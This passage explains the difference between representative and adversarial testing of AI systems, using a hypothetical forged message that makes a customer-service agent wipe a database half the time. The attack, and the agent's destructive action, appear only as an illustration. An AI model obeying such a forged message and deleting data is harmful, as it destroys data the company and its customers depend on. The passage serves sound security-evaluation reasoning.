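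A representative test estimates how often a system will fail if people keep using it as they do now. An adversarial test can show that someone can make the system fail in a particular way, and how much effort that takes. Suppose a particular forged message makes the customer-service agent wipe the database half the time. If ordinary customers send that message by accident once in a billion tasks, it adds one wipe per 2 billion tasks, far below the company's limit. But a former employee who knows the wording would need two attempts on average to wipe the database. The company can reasonably rely on the one-in-2-billion figure if only trusted staff can send messages to the agent, but it should fix the flaw before release if anyone on the internet can.
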